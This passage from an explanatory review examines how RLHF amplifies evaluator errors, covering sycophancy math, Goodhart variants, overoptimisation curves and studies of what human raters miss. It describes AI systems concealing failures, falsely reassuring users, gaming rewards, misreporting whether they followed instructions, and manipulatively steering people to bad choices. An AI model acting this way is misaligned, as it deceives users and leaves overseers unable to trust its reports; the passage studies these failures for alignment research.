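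The Arena votes therefore probably do not fit a single scale, but the misfit is small. Using a single scale loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, after correcting for chance, while a vote can carry up to one bit. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakens the evidence of a misfit, raising the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06.

The link to attention is weaker still, as Xing acknowledges. The votes pool many people and many kinds of question, and pooling can create cycles even when everyone is fully attentive. One model may beat a second mainly on coding questions, the second may beat a third on poetry, and the third may beat the first on something else. Xing found the largest excess on coding prompts, where checking an answer takes effort, but had too little data to be confident. Xing found no excess on mathematics prompts, which the attention account does not easily explain, since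 mathematical errors are also easy to miss.

### What the proofs assume about people

Lang and colleagues describe their model of the evaluator as optimistic. Real people do not compute expected returns, and their mistakes are less orderly than the Bradley–Terry formula implies. The researchers argue that if training goes wrong with evaluators this good, it should go at least as wrong with real ones.

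That argument works for random mistakes but less well for the evaluator's beliefs, which the model holds fixed. A real evaluator who discovers one concealed failure will be less likely to trust the next log that shows no errors, and may start running the program to check. This could remove the benefit of hiding failures, or it could lead the system to keep proving that its work is good. The model also assumes a single evaluator with one set of values, whereas companies pool the judgments of many people, who may interpret the same log differently.

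Another assumption is that the evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the world, not on what the system tells them. This leaves out what may be the most direct way to mislead someone. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. When an assistant works alone and then reports back, the report may be most of what the user sees.

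The model also includes only what happens during the interaction. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this setting from a problem of prediction, in which people rate an answer before they have experienced its consequences. Someone can see and understand all of a piece of advice and still be wrong about how well it will work out.

Xing likewise assumes the formula without deriving it. It resembles what rational inattention implies for a person facing one particular set of facts, but Xing applies it more broadly. Because $\beta$ is never negative, closer attention in the formula can only move people towards the better answer. That seems right for a typing error or a false date, but more doubtful for a long, persuasive argument with a subtle flaw, where a reader who follows every step may end up more convinced than one who skims.

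Both models also assume that each output has one true value, which the evaluator would recognise with enough information and care. This is easy to accept for a software installation but harder for replies about suicide and self-harm, on which trained professionals disagreed even after reading the same text.

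## Mathematical analysis of what optimisation does to evaluator errors

Training can spread an error from 2% of a model's outputs to most of them if the outputs with the error score slightly higher than the rest. At 2%, the error looks minor when evaluators check a sample. The theorem on deceptive inflation and overjustification doesn't cover this growth, but the exact solution to the RLHF objective describes it.

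### How training reweights outputs

Let $\lambda$ be the price that the policy pays for moving away from the reference model (the $\tau$ of the earlier formula), and suppose that training can reach any set of probabilities. The best policy is then

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

Each output's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$, and $Z_\lambda$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this with an identity that holds for every policy $\pi$:

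$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \lambda \log Z_\lambda - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

The left side is the objective. On the right, $\lambda \log Z_\lambda$ is the same for every policy, and the divergence from $\pi_\lambda$ is zero for $\pi_\lambda$ itself and positive for any other policy. So $\pi_\lambda$ maximises the objective.

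Training multiplies the odds of one output over another by $e^{(r_1 - r_0)/\lambda}$. A reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when $\lambda$ is 0.01. The policy can therefore end up producing an answer almost every time even if evaluators only slightly prefer it. Real training only approximates this solution, because the same parameters have to handle every prompt.

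### A rare error among three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. True quality is the probability that an output is acceptable. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data favours.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
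| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad but appealing | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On ordinary outputs this reward looks reliable. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and if a developer drew pairs of outputs at random, it would put fewer than 4% of them in the wrong order. Gans gives the mean quality before training and its limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The values in between follow from the formula:

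| $\lambda$ | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mainly removes the mediocre output, whose reward is well below the other two, and quality rises. Once that output is gone, the only way to raise the reward is to replace the good output with the bad one, which scores 0.02 more. Mean reward rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. From $\lambda = 0.01$ to $\lambda = 0.005$, mean reward rises by 0.009 while quality falls by 0.229.

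The arithmetic is the same whether the error is in the reward model or in the evaluators' own judgment, but new comparisons that include the bad output would correct only an error in the reward model.

Developers can also optimise for a reward without training, by sampling $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest reward (best-of-$N$ selection). In Gans's example, this raises quality to 0.844 at $N = 4$, but from $N = 19$ onwards the result is worse than a single random answer. The chance that at least one sample is the bad output is $1 - 0.98^N$, and selection always keeps that output when it appears. If developers' objectives may change, Gans recommends selecting among the model's outputs at the time of use rather than changing the model. This makes it easier to switch rewards later, but selecting by a faulty reward fails in the same way as training on it.

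### Which errors training amplifies

Some evaluator errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that overrates every output by the same amount. This reward still ranks outputs correctly, so optimisation does not lower quality. The damage depends on which outputs the evaluator overrates.

Shapira and colleagues make this precise. Let $g(y)$ be any property of an answer, such as 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training changes the average of $g$ by

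$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda}\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\, e^{r/\lambda}\big)$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the property tend to have larger weights $e^{r/\lambda}$. The formula uses only the reference model's answers and their rewards, so in principle developers can predict the direction of the change before training.

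For sycophancy, let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average weight among agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among corrections. The change in the share of agreeing answers is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_\lambda}$$

so sycophancy grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\lambda}$ is close to $1 + r/\lambda$, and the change is approximately

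$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda}\,\big(\text{mean reward of agreement} - \text{mean reward of correction}\big)$$

This is the mean-gap condition. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average.

Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of change, because the exponential gives the highest scores most of the weight. In a variation on one of the paper's counterexamples, every correction scores 1, and agreeing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred, which scores 2. Corrections have a much higher mean score, so weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. But once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.22, the rare agreeing answers that score 2 get enough weight to raise sycophancy above its starting level. The developers could not have predicted this rise from average scores alone.

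Shapira and colleagues also argue that a reference model that is confident in its knowledge is almost immune, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. This holds for weak optimisation but not in general. In Gans's example, the bad output starts with a probability of 2%, so $p(1-p)$ is about 0.02, yet strong optimisation still raises that probability to nearly 100%.

Best-of-$N$ selection has a similar formula: the change equals $N \operatorname{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the answer's reward quantile, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Since only ranks matter, the margin by which an answer beats the others has no effect.

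### How evaluators' bias enters the reward

Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement only if the reward already contains one. Shapira and colleagues trace this preference to evaluators' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. For each pair, they take the log-odds that evaluators choose the agreeing answer, then average these over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the evaluators exactly and comparisons are unlimited, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing answers and corrections.

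Because the average is over log-odds, agreement can win most comparisons and still score lower. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 70% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 63% of comparisons overall, yet their mean reward is about 0.16 below that of corrections. Weak optimisation would make this model less sycophantic. When no single scale fits the choices, as with Xing's unevenly attentive evaluators, the bias and the reward can have opposite signs. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316 while the fitted reward favours correction by 0.066.

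Evaluators might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's false belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. If they are right, that would be a reason to have someone other than the user rate the answers.

### Testing the prediction on reward models

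Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. Some of their prompts were factual questions that included a mistaken suggestion from the user. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges a correct answer by asking whether the model is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, which had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons.

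The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrective answers had the higher mean reward on the rest, so these models did not generally reward agreement more than correction.

The researchers then applied best-of-$N$ selection to answers from a different model. As predicted, sycophancy rose with $N$ on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the rest. This result is less surprising because the same reward model measured the tilt for or against agreement and selected the answers. It mainly shows that a tilt measured on one model's instructed answers carries over to another model's ordinary ones. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, but one pair of models cannot show which part of the training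 was responsible.

The two instructions may have changed more than agreement. Supportive answers might be warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also have no false belief to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Nobody collected human choices between these answers, so the experiment cannot separate evaluators' bias from reward-model error.

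### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy from the same formulas. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, they look for the one closest to the ordinary RLHF solution. Training finds it if the developers subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

$$c = \max\!\Big(0,\; \lambda \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

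If every agreeing answer scores 0.3 more than every correction, the penalty is 0.3, which exactly removes the advantage. If corrections already score high enough relative to agreeing answers, the penalty is zero. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of resources, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that prevents agreeing answers from increasing on average.

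To apply the penalty, developers need to know which prompts contain a false belief. This is easy for a test set with known answers, much harder for ordinary conversations, and hardest where evaluators share the user's mistake, which is where the penalty would matter most. Developers also need an automatic detector of agreement, and a policy under optimisation pressure may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing. The constraint also leaves in place any sycophancy the model had before RLHF.

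The researchers did not test their penalty, but they cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. Whether the exact penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one is still an open question.

### Four varieties of Goodhart's law

Sycophancy is only one way approval and quality can diverge. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

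Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. If an evaluator's judgments equal quality plus random error, the highest-rated answers tend to be those with lucky errors. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. With both averages set to zero, an answer judged at $j$ has an expected quality of

$$j \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

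If quality and evaluator error have equal variance, an answer that looks 2 points better than average is on average 1 point better. Quality still rises with approval, but more slowly, so this kind of error cannot explain a decline in quality. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider it the easiest kind to deal with, since someone who knows how noisy the judgments are can discount them accordingly.

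Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches outputs unlike those on which the evaluator's habits worked. For example, if longer answers are usually better, evaluators and reward models come to favour length, and training then produces answers so long that further length adds nothing. Gans's bad output is another example, because the correlation of 0.88 holds for typical outputs but fails for the highest-scoring one. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes abruptly as optimisation increases.

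Causal Goodhart occurs when optimisation targets a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Careful writers tend to cite sources, so an evaluator may reasonably take citations as a sign of care. A policy that learns to add citations gets the evaluator's approval without being any more careful.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose goals differ from the evaluator's causes the measure to fail. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that this category is too broad, and that it depends on agents while at least the regressional and extremal categories are statistical. This matters because the same training run can be classified in different ways. Someone who thinks of the policy as an agent pursuing reward could call the case of the robot hand that hovered in front of its object adversarial, while someone who looks only at the images could call it extremal.

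### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues provided the classic measurements of overoptimisation in 2022. Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies that imitated it had between 3 million and 3 billion. As optimisation increased, the gold score typically rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the results:

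$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. For best-of-$N$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

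Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores held up for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, although the researchers tested only these two sizes. They attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart and thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart.

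These curves measure reward-model error, not the evaluator gap, so not all of the paper's suggestions apply to human evaluators. For example, the researchers calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model $k$ times during optimisation would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. But the fresh labels would not correct any blind spot that the evaluators share.

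Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula also fitted their results. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. GPT-4 can prefer a wrong answer, so these results do not measure the evaluator gap either.

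Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons, $M$, to the analysis. With a divergence budget of $K$, they found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The square root comes from selection among random draws. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the mean, and picking it produces a divergence of about $\log n$. A divergence limit of $K$ therefore allows a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ outputs, which limits how good an output they can identify. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimisation adds no gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

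Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. For the smallest proxy, though, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

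In an analysis of selection methods summarised in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found that true reward does not always rise and then fall. Depending on the conditions, it can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### When a penalty on distance fails

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty on a policy's distance from its starting point, which should contain errors that grow with that distance, worked no better than stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

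Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if errors have a heavy tail, meaning the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$, entirely because of errors. One in a million of the reference model's outputs then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains at least about 10 in mean reward, for a divergence of about 0.08. A policy that produces outputs scoring above 100,000 one time in 10,000 gains the same amount, for a divergence of about 0.001. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any mean reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, so its true quality hardly changes.

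This does not work with normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is 1, a policy that scored above 100 a tenth of the time would also gain about 10, but its divergence would be about 500. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes quality grow without bound.

The researchers then examined two open reward models. The scores of 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A search for unusually high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best example 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 for a gain of about 0.026. The researchers concluded that heavy tails were unlikely in these models but possible in later ones. They also noted that training may not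 find the policies described in their proof, and that such policies cannot exist if the reward has an upper limit.

However, light tails alone are not enough to stop quality from falling. It still falls in Gans's example, where the rewards all lie between 0.48 and 0.64 and so have essentially no tail. Error and quality are not independent in that example, because the worst output has the largest error. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably violate the independence assumption too. Evaluators' errors seem especially likely to do so, since concealing a failure makes an answer both worse and more overrated.

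The heavy-tailed policies in that proof stay close to the reference model in quality, so they are mostly useless rather than harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, and use "strong" for cases where more optimisation makes things worse. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form occurs.

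*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) measures distance with a Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence, which penalises making very rare outputs common more heavily. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting this divergence also limits how far the mean reward can rise. This prevents unlimited exploitation of the reward model, but it does not guarantee that the remaining gain reflects quality.

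A model's accuracy can also fall sharply while its reported divergence from the reference model stays small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a training run on legal questions in which the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the reported divergence was only 0.007. If that figure covered whole answers, a standard inequality would limit the change in accuracy from the reference model to about 6 percentage points. The figure is therefore probably an average per token, and the divergence over a whole answer would be larger. By the end of training, on a separate set of 320 questions, 141 of the model's answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

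Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave out the explicit distance penalty and hedge against errors in the reward. They minimise the worst-case regret across all rewards within a set distance of the learned one, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true reward. This spreads probability over several high-scoring answers. In Gans's example, an error budget of 0.1 would give the bad output a probability of 60% and the good one 40%, for a quality of 0.6. That is better than the 0.4 from pure reward maximisation but below the starting value of 0.743.

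In experiments, the method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. A more conventional approach, which maximises the worst-case reward, reached only 0.79. The gold score again came from a model, so the experiment tested protection against reward-model error. If evaluators share a strong bias, the true reward can fall well outside the range the method considers. To set a wide enough range, developers would have to know roughly how wrong their evaluators are.

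## Studies of what human evaluators miss

To find out how wrong evaluators are, researchers need to compare their judgments with more reliable judgments of the same outputs. Reliable judgments are expensive, so annotation projects often check whether annotators agree with each other instead. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They warn that agreement shows only that a judgment is repeatable. Annotators who share a mistaken assumption will agree on the same wrong judgment.

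Harvey and colleagues trace bad labels to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Not all of these are the evaluator's mistakes. A rater who overlooks a false date has made an error, but one who never sees what an assistant did may have an impossible task. Two raters who disagree on a subjective question may both be right.

### Crowd workers and experts

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares labels from ordinary crowd workers and screened experts in the MultiPref dataset, which contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts rated each comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time, so the main analysis keeps only the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. The experts' verdict differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these, mostly because one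 group called a tie. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

Both sets of labels still ranked the six models in the same order, because disagreements cancel out in an average when they favour each model about equally often. Jha calculates that luck also played a part. Switching from experts to crowd workers typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping places. With shifts of the same size, a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of changing, and a ranking of twenty would almost certainly change.

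Jha conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement, since they learn from individual labels, but did not train one. How much they inherit depends on whether experts and crowd workers differ systematically, and some of the reversals must be chance. If every rater, expert or not, independently picked the better answer 82% of the time, two unanimous pairs from a single pool would still name opposite winners on about 9% of items. Jha's second dataset also suggests that a gap in expertise doesn't explain all the reversals. It compares two knowledgeable groups, the researchers who created a benchmark called MT-Bench and experts they recruited, who named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items, almost as often as the experts and crowd workers did.

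The AI judges' verdicts in Jha's study offer a hint that the crowd and the experts differ systematically. Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of the comparisons, showing each pair of answers in both orders. When a model gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Over all items the difference was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the three models chance could explain it. Swapping the order of the answers had a much larger effect, reversing the models' verdicts on 24% to 45% of items. The models may lean toward the crowd because developers trained them on crowd workers' preferences, though Jha did not test this. If so, an AI grader like these would pass the crowd's habits on to models trained on its verdicts.

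MultiPref has no answer key to check the experts' labels against, so those labels do not establish what the crowd workers missed. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied how to match each comparison to a rater who knows the subject, but their raters were computer programs.

### Assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) checked raters against a stricter standard. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the answers, a second rated their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive they were. For the stricter standard, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves for each type of error.

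The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter than ordinary ones and so made fewer claims. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, but the crowd workers marked more, apparently because they took hesitation as a sign of error.

Perceived quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, but this could be because assertiveness makes an answer seem better or because better answers tend to be more assertive. The hidden instructions are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled them. Answers written under the assertive instruction received slightly higher quality ratings than ordinary ones, and answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest. The researchers knew their hypothesis when they checked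 for errors, and they concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each type of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request, which anyone can see at a glance, lowered it most. Factual errors, which take work to find, and statements that misrepresented the request lowered it much less.

### Imitated style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the models' answers as equal or better. But training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers did not improve the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and sometimes lowered them.

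One prompt asked how actor-critic, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, improves on the older REINFORCE algorithm. ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation model's was wrong throughout. A reader who did not know the subject would have had little reason to prefer either answer.

The raters and the standard tests scored different answers, so the study does not measure how many errors the raters missed. The imitation models had also improved at following instructions, which the original models often failed to do at all. Raters may have been right to reward that improvement, even though they overrated the models' knowledge. The researchers left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably, so the raters judged comparatively easy material. GPT-4's ratings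 showed the same trends as the crowd workers', which suggests that an AI grader of the time would not have corrected the overrating.

### Time to check

Gudibande and colleagues suggest that raters without expertise or a lot of time may miss factual errors. They did not vary the time, so their results can't separate the effect of limited time from that of limited expertise. Separating them would require randomly assigning different time limits to similar raters judging the same answers.

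The evidence in Hosking's study is indirect. The same crowd workers, under the same conditions, agreed more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). This could mean that they did not spend long enough checking facts, or that they had different ideas of what counts as a factual error. The Gemini rater whose timer was halved described her working conditions, but nobody measured how many more errors she missed.

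### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer truthful corrections to answers that convincingly agree with a user's misconception. To make the agreement convincing, they had a model write 4,096 candidate answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Both people and the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 sometimes chose the sycophantic answer, even over a correction that explained the user's mistake. Because the sycophantic answers were selected this way, the result indicates how people might respond to a highly capable sycophant, but not how often they favour false agreement in ordinary comparisons.

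Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied ordinary comparisons from three datasets of human preferences. An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The gap below is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

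| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the simple account that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that correct preferences can also lead to sycophancy. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters will rightly reward agreement, and a reward model may wrongly learn that agreement is good in general, even though the evaluators made no mistake.

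The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favoured the response that sided with the user when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. These voters are real users of the site, whereas HH-RLHF's crowd workers judged responses as if they had written the requests. The contrast fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. The measurements also depend on the AI grader, which matched the human verdict on about 92% of test examples. Two other graders produced gaps in the same direction.

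Other experiments also suggest that people rate flattery favorably when it is directed at them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites studies in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and sycophantic models as less biased. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), people who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using the model.

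### Reading the report without the log

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether people could tell from an AI agent's text alone whether it had followed instructions about how to do a task. For example, an agent told to open fifty files one at a time might agree, then read them all with a single batch command. Nine non-expert raters classified 29 matched pairs of sessions without seeing the log of the agent's actions. In 15 cases the agent had complied, and the majority of raters recognised none of them. The raters also agreed with each other only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

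The raters got none of the 15 right, which a lack of information doesn't fully explain. Random guessing among the three possible classifications should have got about five right, so the raters must have leaned towards other answers. Six AI models judged the same texts and were correct 40–53% of the time on average, which suggests that the text contained some clues. A program that checked the logs was right at least 95% of the time.

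Shin also presents a theorem that no reader of the text, human or AI, can detect the gap between what an agent promised and what it did. The theorem is about the part of the agent's behaviour that the text does not predict, so it is true almost by definition, and it does not establish how large that part is. The study is small, has a single author, and used models that newer ones have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. It does support the modest conclusion that ratings based only on the text are a poor guide to whether an agent followed a procedure. Showing raters the log is a fairly clear remedy, because the log contained the missing information.

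### Bad advice that people called helpful

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions with an AI adviser. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in September 2026. Each participant faced three decisions, either financial ones, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as handling a fight with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three bad ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

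One adviser was neutral. Another was secretly told it would earn 100 points if the user chose a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the good one. A third had the same objective and a set of established manipulation tactics. In the financial decisions, participants switched to a bad option about 60% of the time with either manipulative adviser. With the neutral adviser, the rate was 28.3% according to the preprint's results and 35.8% according to its abstract. In the emotional decisions, the rate was about 42% with a manipulative adviser and 13% with the neutral one. Adding the tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

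Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the published version, in which the manipulative advisers made the odds of preferring a bad option about five to eight times higher. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported this as people choosing bad options five to eight times more often, which confuses odds with frequency. The frequency rose by at most 38 percentage points.

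Most participants still called their adviser helpful:

| Decisions | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

In the financial decisions, the neutral adviser received the most approval, so training on these ratings would still have favoured it, though by less than the harm warranted. In the emotional decisions, the neutral adviser and the manipulative adviser without tactics were rated almost equally, so training would barely have favoured good advice over bad. Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants about ulterior motives, but in the financial scenarios 13% of those with the manipulative adviser without tactics mentioned signs of them, as did 29% of those whose adviser used tactics.

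In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model, which was told to argue either for or against the theory. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than did those who heard the case against it. Training on such ratings would reward a model for misleading people. The model increased belief in the theory much less when the researchers told it to give only accurate information, and a later correction reversed the increase.

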